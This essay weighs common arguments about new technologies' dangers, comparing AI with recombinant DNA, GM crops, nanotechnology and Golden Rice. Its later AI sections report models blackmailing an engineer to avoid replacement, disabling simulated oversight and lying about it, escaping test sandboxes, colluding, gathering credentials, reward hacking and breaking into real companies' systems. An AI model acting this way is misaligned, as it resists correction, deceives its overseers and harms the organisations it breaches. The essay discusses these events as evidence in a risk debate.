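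OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has presented AI both as exceptional and as something familiar. In July 2023 it wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be "the most impactful technology humanity has ever invented". In January 2024, while defending itself against a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, it compared training its models to the broad education people receive. Training resembles reading in some ways, but a person who has read many newspapers cannot answer millions of readers a day. Newspapers fear that capacity, which OpenAI sells.

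Other pairs of statements are easier to reconcile. In May 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told US senators that GPT-4, then the company's best model, was a tool and not a creature. He had also warned that future systems could do grievous harm. Both statements can be true because they concern different systems.

Companies can also use AI's novelty to argue for special treatment from regulators. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that people treat AI as so unprecedented that it deserves special rules, exemptions from liability and delayed accountability. On this account, hype and alarm serve the same end, because both present AI as something ordinary law cannot handle. That may describe some lobbying, but it does not settle whether ordinary law can handle AI, since a company may have a selfish reason for saying something true.

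### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and use "normal" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. Researchers may improve a method quickly, but companies must then build products that work, and people and organisations must learn to use them. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and a person who builds a simple app with it as an early adopter. Society then adapts, which takes longest.

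Safety concerns slow AI at each stage of development and use. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because their developers could not let them learn from as many crashes as AlphaZero did from lost games.

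Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the transformation will take decades and that people can stay in control by fairly ordinary means. Developers can audit systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and people can intervene when something goes wrong. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs.

The claim that nothing relevant is new still needs a defence. The obvious candidate for a new property is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that most limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in institutions, regulation and the difficulty of adoption, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.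 Few people who argue that a technology is nothing new name the property on which their argument depends, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

The guide also says that "normal" does not mean mundane, and it expects social effects that nobody can predict. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, predicted that the phrase would be widely misinterpreted. People may repeat the slogan without the argument about bottlenecks. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) is closer to the simple argument that AI is nothing new. It says that the questions AI raises are new "but not fundamentally different", and it expects neither salvation nor extinction. The familiarity of questions about how organisations use AI is weak evidence about extinction, because that fear concerns systems that organisations no longer control.

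### The critics' reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals took years to install sepsis tools, but doctors began using chatbots without waiting for them. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two figures probably measure different things, so neither shows how fast AI is changing medicine.

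The deeper dispute is about the outside limits. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, inside AI companies that are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. A superintelligent system could then help overcome the other bottlenecks, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. If so, the limits are not outside the system's reach, and electricity is a poor comparison because it could not help remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

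The group also thinks that auditing and monitoring will work only while AI is near human ability. It compares this to computer security, where good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals but not from a national intelligence service determined to get in. Whether future AI will be more like the criminal or the intelligence service depends on its abilities and goals, which cannot be worked out from the history of electricity.

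Other critics question the reasoning itself. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it continuous with older technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a large share of human work, and calls that highly abnormal. These disputes are partly about the word "normal", because a change can be enormous and still be gradual or controllable.

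Some of the disagreement can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals led a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question in spring 2025. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* recorded a statistical tie. A tie is equally consistent with a ceiling near the human level and with systems that are about to pass it.

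In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since given much more attention to recursive self-improvement. In November they announced a research organisation and called advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology". They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and capabilities to keep improving quickly. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

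This is not a "nothing new" argument. Their research agenda starts with measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, because they see a widening gap between how well AI does on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement could reply that much AI engineering is easy to check, since a new design either performs better or does not. The tests will need to show which kind of work limits progress.

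### The human frailty argument

Some people locate the familiar part in human beings. They say that AI is dangerous because people are careless, greedy or gullible, as they have always been, and that society should work on those failings rather than on scenarios of rebellious machines. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in steps, here slightly condensed:

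1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have other good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The claim that technology causes harm only through human frailty may be false. Swoboda and colleagues imagine separate groups of researchers who each behave sensibly but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to notice the combination is itself a frailty, but then every harm from technology counts as a result of human frailty. The claim becomes true by definition, and advice to "reduce the relevant frailties" no longer gives any practical guidance.

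It may also be impossible to reduce human frailties enough. Some researchers argue that people are too limited to monitor AI that matches or exceeds their abilities. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt human judgment.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that people have other reasons to reduce their failings, but deny that this justifies neglecting takeover scenarios. Society can work on both, and it may need the scenarios to learn which failings matter. The case of Bt crops supports their view. Skipping refuges is an ordinary human failing, but regulators knew to require refuges only because entomologists had worked out how insects would inherit resistance.

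They also object that people learned to manage most technologies through accidents but may get only one chance with superintelligent AI. This objection holds only if such a system is possible and dangerous, which the frailty argument does not settle. But it does show that "people have always muddled through" is based on technologies whose accidents left survivors who could learn from them.

### "This time is different"

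Opponents of a technology make the opposite argument, that it has a property no earlier technology had, so the usual safeguards will fail. This argument has the same weakness, because everything new has some new property and only a few of these do harm. Sinsheimer was broadly right that biologists were moving genes in ways that seldom occur in nature, but most animal genes do nothing useful in bacteria, and the feared epidemics never came. Bill Joy warned about self-replication, which would have been dangerous in a nanomachine, but none of the products that companies later sold could copy themselves. The warning about nanotubes held up because it concerned a specific dangerous property that the long, stiff ones did have.

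Statements about AI vary in the same way. A Prospect magazine article describes a forecast, associated with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, that warns that AI's goals and motivations are unknowable and dangerous. That may be true, but unknowability is not in itself a mechanism of harm. Kokotajlo has also pointed to current AI systems that seem to deceive their users, a claim other researchers can check. The Project's claim about self-improvement is also useful, because it describes a mechanism and gives rough dates.

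Precedents can also support alarm. Investigators of the 1986 space shuttle Challenger explosion learned that engineers and managers had grown used to warning signs because earlier flights had survived them. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the same conditions exist at AI companies, and also draws comparisons with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It acknowledges that the evidence fits this pattern but does not prove it, and that AI researchers are more aware of the danger than NASA was.

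It also proposes a test for whether companies' frequent revisions of their safety policies reflect what they have learned or what they have got used to. If the revisions tend to follow new safety findings, the companies are probably learning, but if they tend to follow a competitor's moves, the comparison with Challenger looks stronger.

A speaker can thus make AI look safe by comparing it with electricity, or dangerous by comparing it with Challenger, before giving any evidence about AI. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the superintelligence picture and compare AI with bureaucracy instead in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Each comparison rests on a real similarity, but the speaker still has to show that this similarity is the one that matters for the danger in question.

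### Naming the property

A good version of either argument names the property that would make the new technology dangerous and describes a test for it. A speaker who does this can no longer say "it is nothing new" of everything, because the test may show otherwise, as it did for the Brazil nut soybean. But people can test only for what they have thought of, so they also need broad searches for unexpected differences, like the one that found the extra proteins in the rice. They also need to ask how people will use the product, since no test of a soybean would have revealed the loss of milkweed.

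AI is harder to test. Researchers could test nanotubes by injecting them into a few mice before many workers had breathed any in. An AI system that fails to escape its overseers in a trial may be unable to escape, may not be inclined to, or may have recognised the trial. Researchers can still measure the abilities that escape would require, such as doing open-ended research or deceiving a monitor. Low scores on those tests support the comparison with older technologies for now, but the next model will need to be tested too.

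## "It is too speculative"

When someone names the property that would make a technology dangerous, others often reply that the danger is too speculative. Biologists heard this objection in the 1970s about gut bacteria that could spread cancer, Drexler heard it later about grey goo, and AI researchers hear it now about systems that escape human control. The objection can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may not refute the others.

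### What the phrase can mean

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | "Nobody can build an assembler" | A working example, in nature or the laboratory, of the step that supposedly cannot happen |
| It is very unlikely | "Weeds will hardly ever become resistant" | A well-founded estimate showing that the chance is too large to ignore, given the size of the harm |
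| There is no evidence yet | "No study shows that nanotubes harm anyone" | An observation that is clearly more probable if the danger is real |
| It is too early to act | "Worry about that when it exists" | Proof that protection takes longer to prepare than the danger may take to arrive |

People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Astronomers think a large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth in any given century, but they know it has happened before, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to practise changing its course.

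Calling something impossible is the boldest of the four claims, because a single working example refutes it, as happened with Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power. Calling it very unlikely is safer but incomplete. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic that would kill a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives, and a precaution that halves the chance saves 50 lives on average. Whether the precaution is worth taking also depends on how burdensome it is, which the phrase "very unlikely" leaves out.

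"There is no evidence yet" is often true, but it counts against the danger only if somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found it. "It is too early to act" is a claim about timing. If a safeguard takes ten years to develop and the danger may arrive in five to thirty years, people who wait until they are sure may be too late. But early work is wasted if nobody yet knows what the technology will look like.

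A critic who cannot show that a mechanism is impossible may object instead that evidence for it is lacking, and listeners may not notice that this objection is much weaker.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

People who speculate can make mistakes in reasoning too. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007), a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, described one that he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, which he called "foreshortening the conditional". The speaker starts with "if", suggesting that some development is possible, and goes on to a consequence that needs attention at once, so that by the end of the sentence the development looks inevitable.

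Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the condition and accuse anyone who questions the research of complicity in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. He criticised opponents of enhancement on the same grounds.

He also collected the ways writers make a remote future look close. A Guardian article called a forecast of routine brain implants within thirty years "anything but" far-fetched, on the grounds that it was the most conservative of several being debated. The writer consulted no brain researchers on the point. Other writers extended Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, to technology in general.

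Nordmann contrasted these cases with a forecast he did not object to, that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if global warming continues. People who heard it asked whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it, questions they could investigate in the present. A listener can test any warning the same way, by checking whether the speaker looks for evidence about the "if" or skips over it.

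Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that people should not waste it on incredible futures. He preferred that ethicists examine what is already happening, such as the promises researchers make to win funding, or wait for a real problem such as the toxicity of nanoparticles.

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, replied that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. An unlikely outcome can also be worth preparing for if it is bad enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation by drawing on the history of environmental ethics, and argues that speculating lets people notice values and raise questions that they would otherwise miss. Grunwald takes a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection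 on future technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge they are claiming, but he would call the result exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

Only some of Nordmann's examples of remote possibilities still look remote. Nobody has stopped ageing or built the molecular factories that some enthusiasts expected within 20 to 50 years. But he also listed machines that read thoughts, and in 2023 researchers in Texas used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers were listening to, though only after each volunteer had cooperated for many hours. Another of his examples was a proposal to change criminal law because machines would increasingly act on their own. In 2026 AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into real companies' systems without anyone directing them to.

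Ethicists who had followed his advice to wait would therefore have started late on at least two subjects. His point about reasoning still holds, but a speaker can address it by attaching a probability. Saying "There is a 5 per cent chance that this will happen" keeps the "if" and prompts the listener to ask where the 5 per cent comes from.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

*Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, applies Nordmann's criticism to Drexler's molecular nanotechnology, which people discussed first as possible and then as on its way. A few years earlier, people had argued publicly over whether it was possible at all.

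Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared a Nobel prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that molecular assemblers could never work, and Drexler challenged him in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and the three that followed.

Smalley pictured an assembler as a robot arm with fingers that would pick up atoms and put them in place. To control a chemical reaction, the arm would have to hold every atom near the site. But the fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit in a space about a nanometre across. The atoms at the fingertips would also bond to the atom they were carrying, so the fingers would be too sticky to let go.

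Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and their atoms would be held in place by their bonds to neighbouring atoms. He pointed to living cells, where enzymes steer chemical reactions and ribosomes build proteins from smaller molecules without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that needs dry conditions. If Drexler's machine was dry, he said, it needed a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

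Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would carry the molecules and keep them apart until the right moment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought this naive. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will usually react in the wrong way, just as pushing a boy and a girl together cannot make them fall in love. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

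Living cells are a counterexample to the broad version of Smalley's objection. If thick, sticky fingers ruled out all precise building with molecules, ribosomes could not work. But cells are evidence only that wet machinery can build the materials of living things. They were Drexler's best evidence, but they did not support his move to dry factories, for which he relied on calculation.

Each man also treated the other side's failure as proof that he was right. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, although few chemists had tried to test it. Smalley took Drexler's failure to describe a working method as a tacit admission that none existed. He ended by complaining that Drexler had frightened children, citing 30 school essays he had read for a talk, nearly half of which took self-copying nanobots for granted. Children's fear is a reason to find out whether such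 nanobots are possible, but it isn't evidence either way.

Smalley died in 2005. The next year a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments. Researchers have managed some of the steps. Shortly before the letters appeared, a team at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. In 2017 chemists in Manchester reported a molecular machine that they could program to make any of four products. The machine worked in liquid, and neither device could copy itself. More than twenty years after the letters, nobody has built an assembler or shown that one is chemically impossible.

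### How long a fear stays speculative

The hazards of recombinant DNA were also speculative in 1971, when Pollack telephoned Berg. Nobody had seen bacteria spread a cancer gene, just as nobody had seen grey goo. Unlike with grey goo, researchers found a way to test Pollack's fear without waiting for an epidemic.

| Fear | First raised | First telling test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bt pollen devastates monarch butterflies | 1999 | Field studies, 2001 | 2 |
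| Gut bacteria spread cancer genes | 1971 | Mice given bacteria with a tumour virus's genes, 1979 | 8 |
| Carbon nanotubes act like asbestos | 1998 | Mice injected with nanotubes, 2008 | 10 |
| Self-copying machines consume the living world | 1986 | None | 40 so far |

A fear can be tested early if the dangerous thing already exists or if researchers can find a safe substitute for it. In the recombinant DNA tests, mice and a mouse virus stood in for people and human cancer. Nobody can test whether an assembler would run away until somebody builds one. The timing also depends on effort, since the nanotube experiment took only a week but researchers ran it ten years after the question was raised.

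The four claims did not do equally well in the three older debates.

| Claim | Recombinant DNA | GM crops | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Leading scientists avoided it; Berg's committee would not say "zero risk" | Seldom made | Smalley on assemblers: unresolved |
| Very unlikely | Davis on the spread of engineered bacteria: right so far | Monsanto's scientists on resistance to glyphosate: wrong | Phoenix and Drexler on accidental grey goo: untested |
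| No evidence yet | True of the feared accidents in 1974, and they did not happen | True of glyphosate-resistant weeds in 1996, and they appeared in 2000 | True of nanotubes in 1998, and harm to animals followed |
| Too early to act | Asilomar's organisers on weapons: wrong, since the Soviet programme had begun | Regulators rejected it for Bt crops, and refuges worked where farmers planted them | The British academies on self-copying machines: right so far |

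In all three debates, it was true at first that there was no evidence of harm. Harm later appeared in two of them, so the early lack of evidence did not predict the outcome. Claims about probability were more reliable when they rested on measurements. Davis could point to the weakness of laboratory mutants. The Monsanto scientists relied partly on glyphosate's clean record, but that record dated from before the new crops led farmers to spray it over whole fields of growing plants.

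A dozen entries are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio for any of the claims, and a different choice of speakers would change some of the entries. The claim that it is too early to act was most clearly wrong about weapons, where the people making it could not have known what a secret programme was doing.

### The precautionary principle

People who think a lack of evidence is a poor reason for doing nothing often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the well-known version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rule is modest because it removes one excuse for delay but does not settle which measures are cost-effective.

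Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require people to stop an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids every option, including inaction. Where Bt cotton is banned, for example, farmers spray more insecticide, which has its own risks. A government that applied the rule consistently would have to forbid both the crop and the ban on it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others, especially the risks of things they are used to.

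Defenders of precaution can reply that the risks on the two sides are rarely equal. Sunstein accepted a version of this argument for catastrophes. It can make sense to avoid an option if its worst outcome is far worse than those of the others and nobody can estimate the probabilities. This rule helps only if people agree about the worst outcomes. In the AI debate they do not. Amodei and Speaker Johnson both describe a halt itself as dangerous because it might leave the technology to hostile governments.

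*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, this description covers the risks of both acting early and waiting, but it does not include a way to weigh them.

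Biological weapons are an example. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with the chatbots then available than with the internet alone. That was good evidence about those chatbots. The following year several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Nobody has documented an attack carried out with this kind of help, and it would be too dangerous to test whether novices could actually build a weapon with it.

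The safety report itself became outdated almost as quickly. Published in February 2026 on evidence from before December 2025, it concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. It also noted that the length of task agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have roughly doubled again by July, when agents at OpenAI kept up an intrusion into another company's computers for days.

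### What sceptics about AI dismissed

In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, so he was arguing that it was too early to act.

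Later dismissals were bolder. In a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that machines would have no urge to dominate because they had not evolved to need one. In 2023 LeCun called the debate about existential risk premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. The same year the investor Marc Andreessen argued that the idea of AI deciding to kill people was a category error because machines have no goals, and asked what observation could falsify the fear.

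Some relevant observations came from the companies' own tests. In May 2025, Anthropic published a safety document, called a system card, with its model Claude Opus 4. It reported that in a fictional workplace the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Bengio and colleagues report that other models have switched off simulated oversight in the laboratory and then made false statements about it.

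In the summer of 2026, the behaviour appeared outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that agents in a security test escaped their isolated environment, worked together without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026) reported that a British evaluation had found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

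These events differ in what they show about AI goals. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. That explains much of the models' behaviour, though one older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder explanation. OpenAI's case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Its agents were supposed to solve security puzzles, and most of the puzzles they discussed with one another came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere, and some then began to collect passwords and access that might be generally useful to the group.

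Zador and LeCun had treated an evolved instinct as the source of danger. Some safety researchers had long argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gain access and resources, and in this case the goal was to pass a test. Zador and LeCun could fairly answer that cheating on a test falls far short of domination, and that people shut the agents down.

| What sceptics dismissed | By December 2026 | Result |
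|---|---|---|
| AI systems take harmful actions that nobody directed | Agents broke into real companies' systems | Observed since |
| AI systems deceive the people who check them | Laboratory tests, and signs of it in the British evaluation | Observed since |
| AI systems gather access and resources without any evolved drive | OpenAI's agents did so to pass tests | Observed since, on a small scale |
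| An AI system keeps running where nobody can shut it down | No known case | Not observed |
| AI systems set out to harm people for its own sake | No known case | Not observed |
| AI far more capable than people takes control or kills everyone | No such system exists | Untestable so far |

The list of dismissals is biased, because people remember the ones that held up poorly. Some warnings have held up poorly too. In the same month as Brooks's remark, Elon Musk wrote that something seriously dangerous might happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, nothing had clearly matched his warning, though it was vague enough to be difficult to check.

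Ng's comparison is weaker than it was in 2015, though he could fairly reply that much of today's safety research consists of experiments on language models of a kind that did not exist then. Still, some useful work on AI could start early, while nobody could have done comparable research on the housing problems of Mars. About a decade ago, researchers showed that an AI system playing a boat-racing game would circle round collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI names the same fault, now called reward hacking, as a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in.

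Like grey goo, the largest fear about AI is still untestable, because nobody has built the system it concerns. The conditions that could lead to it are easier to test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) names three: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel, which the United Nations set up, found all three in the OpenAI incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said the uncertainty is no evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the international safety report, so the agreement between the two on these conditions is less independent than it looks.

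Many AI companies have made "if-then" commitments to try to answer the claim that it is too early to act. A company promises that if a model reaches some dangerous level of ability, the company will apply a particular safeguard before going further. This avoids the fault that Nordmann described, because the company takes the costly step only once the "if" has come true. But the commitment works only if somebody notices that this has happened. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now often recognise when they are being tested, which can hide their abilities. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed.

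## "The benefits outweigh the risks"

A promoter who admits that a danger is real can still argue that the technology is worth it. Spelled out, the argument compares expected values, which are gains and losses multiplied by their probabilities:

1. Going ahead has some chance of a gain and some chance of a loss.
2. The gain multiplied by its probability is larger than the loss multiplied by its probability.
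3. People should choose the option with the highest expected value.
4. Therefore they should go ahead.

Suppose a new drug has a 90 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing 20,000 people. The expected gain is 900 lives and the expected loss is 200, so the benefits outweigh the risks by 700. But a year of further tests might come too late for 100 of the 1,000 people and cut the chance of the 20,000 deaths to 0.1 per cent. The expected gain would then be 810 lives and the expected loss 20, a balance of 790. Selling the drug at once is better than never selling it, but testing it first is better still. People who say that the benefits outweigh the risks usually compare only the first two options, and so assume that no slower path would bring the same benefit.

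They also assume somebody can estimate the benefits and the risks, although Monsanto's scientists misjudged how soon weeds would resist glyphosate. They assume people can recover from a loss, so that good and bad results average out over time. They assume the people who bear the risk share the gain, which was not true of organic growers who found GM traces in their harvest.

### Bond's claim about nanotechnology

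All three replies that Swierstra and Rip listed can be made to Philip Bond's claim that halting nanotechnology would be unethical: that the promised benefit is implausible, that its costs exceed it, and that it is no benefit at all. Bond was already making the claim a year before the Swiss Re workshop. Nanobot's *Bond* (2003), a blog post about a speech he gave in Chicago, reports that he liked to "reverse the polarity" on groups that wanted a halt.

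The argument was weakest on plausibility, because Bond didn't explain how the benefits he hoped for would come about or how likely they were. Even the more sober forecasts were hard to check. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, cited a government prediction that nanotechnology sales would reach 1 trillion dollars by 2015, up from about 13 billion in 2004. The consultancy Lux Research later put sales well above a trillion, but it counted finished goods that contained any nanotechnology.

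Bond also listed no harms to weigh against the benefits. Swiss Re itself had warned earlier that year that the unknown risks of nanoparticles might make the technology uninsurable. Estimating losses is Swiss Re's business, so if it doubts that it can estimate these, nobody else should be confident about how the risks compare with the benefits. Bond did not consider a slower path either. The temporary halt that the ETC Group wanted would have delayed few of the cures on his list, since most were years away from any patient. A permanent ban would have done much more harm, including preventing the development of the fat particles used in the Covid-19 vaccines.

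Some deaf people had already rejected the promise that the deaf would hear, but few people would deny that ending hunger is a benefit. Critics more often say that hunger comes from poverty and that a technical remedy treats only the symptom. Supporters can reply that the remedy may arrive before poverty ends.

### What Golden Rice promised

Golden Rice is a much stronger case. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in their grains. Biologists added genes that make the grains produce it too, which turns them yellow. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and that more than half of them die within a year of going blind. The developers offered the technology free to poor farmers, and the children who would bear any risk from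 eating the rice would also get the vitamin.

The early promises for Golden Rice were extravagant. *GM Golden Rice could save a million kids a year*, by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, takes its title from a claim in TIME magazine in 2000. It also quotes an executive of the seed company Zeneca as saying "One month delay = 50,000 blind children." That is 600,000 a year, more than the highest estimate of how many children vitamin A deficiency blinds annually.

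The first version of Golden Rice contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms a day to get enough vitamin A. Greenpeace assumed that the child got no vitamin A from other food, but the rice did contain too little beta-carotene to help much. Later versions contained up to 35 micrograms per gram.

Two small trials tested whether people could absorb the beta-carotene in Golden Rice. In 2009 Guangwen Tang of Tufts University and her colleagues reported that five healthy American adults had converted it efficiently to vitamin A. In 2012 they reported that Chinese children aged six to eight, in a trial of 68, absorbed it about as well as pure beta-carotene in oil and much better than beta-carotene from spinach. About 60 grams of the rice would have given a child 60 per cent of the recommended daily vitamin A.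 The journal retracted the 2012 study in 2015, mainly because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper ethical approval and consent. The retraction removed the best trial in children from the published record, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

Neither trial tested whether families who grew, stored and cooked the rice at home would have healthier children. Greiner (2016), in *Don't Eat the Yellow Rice*, complained that promoters had advertised the rice as a solution before anyone had run such trials. Opponents in the Philippines also cited an Indian study that found the beta-carotene broke down quickly in storage.

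### Counting the lives lost to delay

Wesseler and Zilberman, two agricultural economists, estimated how many healthy years of life India had lost to the delay of Golden Rice. They started from an earlier estimate that the country loses 2.3 million such years annually to early death and disability caused by vitamin A deficiency. On a pessimistic forecast, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them each year. Assuming that farmers could have had the rice from 2002, they put the loss over a decade at about 2 million years. Discounting later years by 3 per cent annually, as health economists often do, reduced the total to 1.4 million.

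They also calculated that the delay made sense only if the Indian government feared a cost of at least 1.7 billion dollars, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. They took this as a measure of the opponents' power. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the figures to blame the opponents. In June 2026 Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* publicised a newer estimate by the researcher Abi Olvera that the delay had killed about 106,000 children worldwide and left 210,000 to 425,000 blind.

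The estimate for India depends heavily on when a variety was ready for farmers. If breeders had none before 2012, opponents cost India nothing in the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman studied, unless they also slowed the breeding. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone found that the rice had performed poorly in test plots in the Philippines. WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* quotes him as saying that its developers had not yet applied for approval. Activists destroyed one test plot in 2013, but Stone thought this had little effect. In 2017 Indian breeders reported that the rice grew poorly partly because, in the version that developers had first chosen, the added DNA had disrupted a gene that the plant needs.

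Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors of Golden Rice, blames the delay on the rules for GM crops, which require developers to choose one version early and test it at great expense. If he is right, regulation contributed even to the breeding problems. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), replying to their critics in *Golden Rice*, maintained that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of years of healthy life. But they had attributed the whole delay to opposition, when part of it occurred because the plant grew badly.

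The number of deaths is uncertain too. Olvera's total averages about 5,300 a year over two decades. The Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 17,000 deaths worldwide to vitamin A deficiency in 2021, far fewer than estimates from the 1990s. Researchers also disagree about how many lives extra vitamin A saves. Taken together, early trials of vitamin A capsules found that they cut child deaths by about a quarter. A trial with about a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found a 4 per cent fall, which could have been due to chance.

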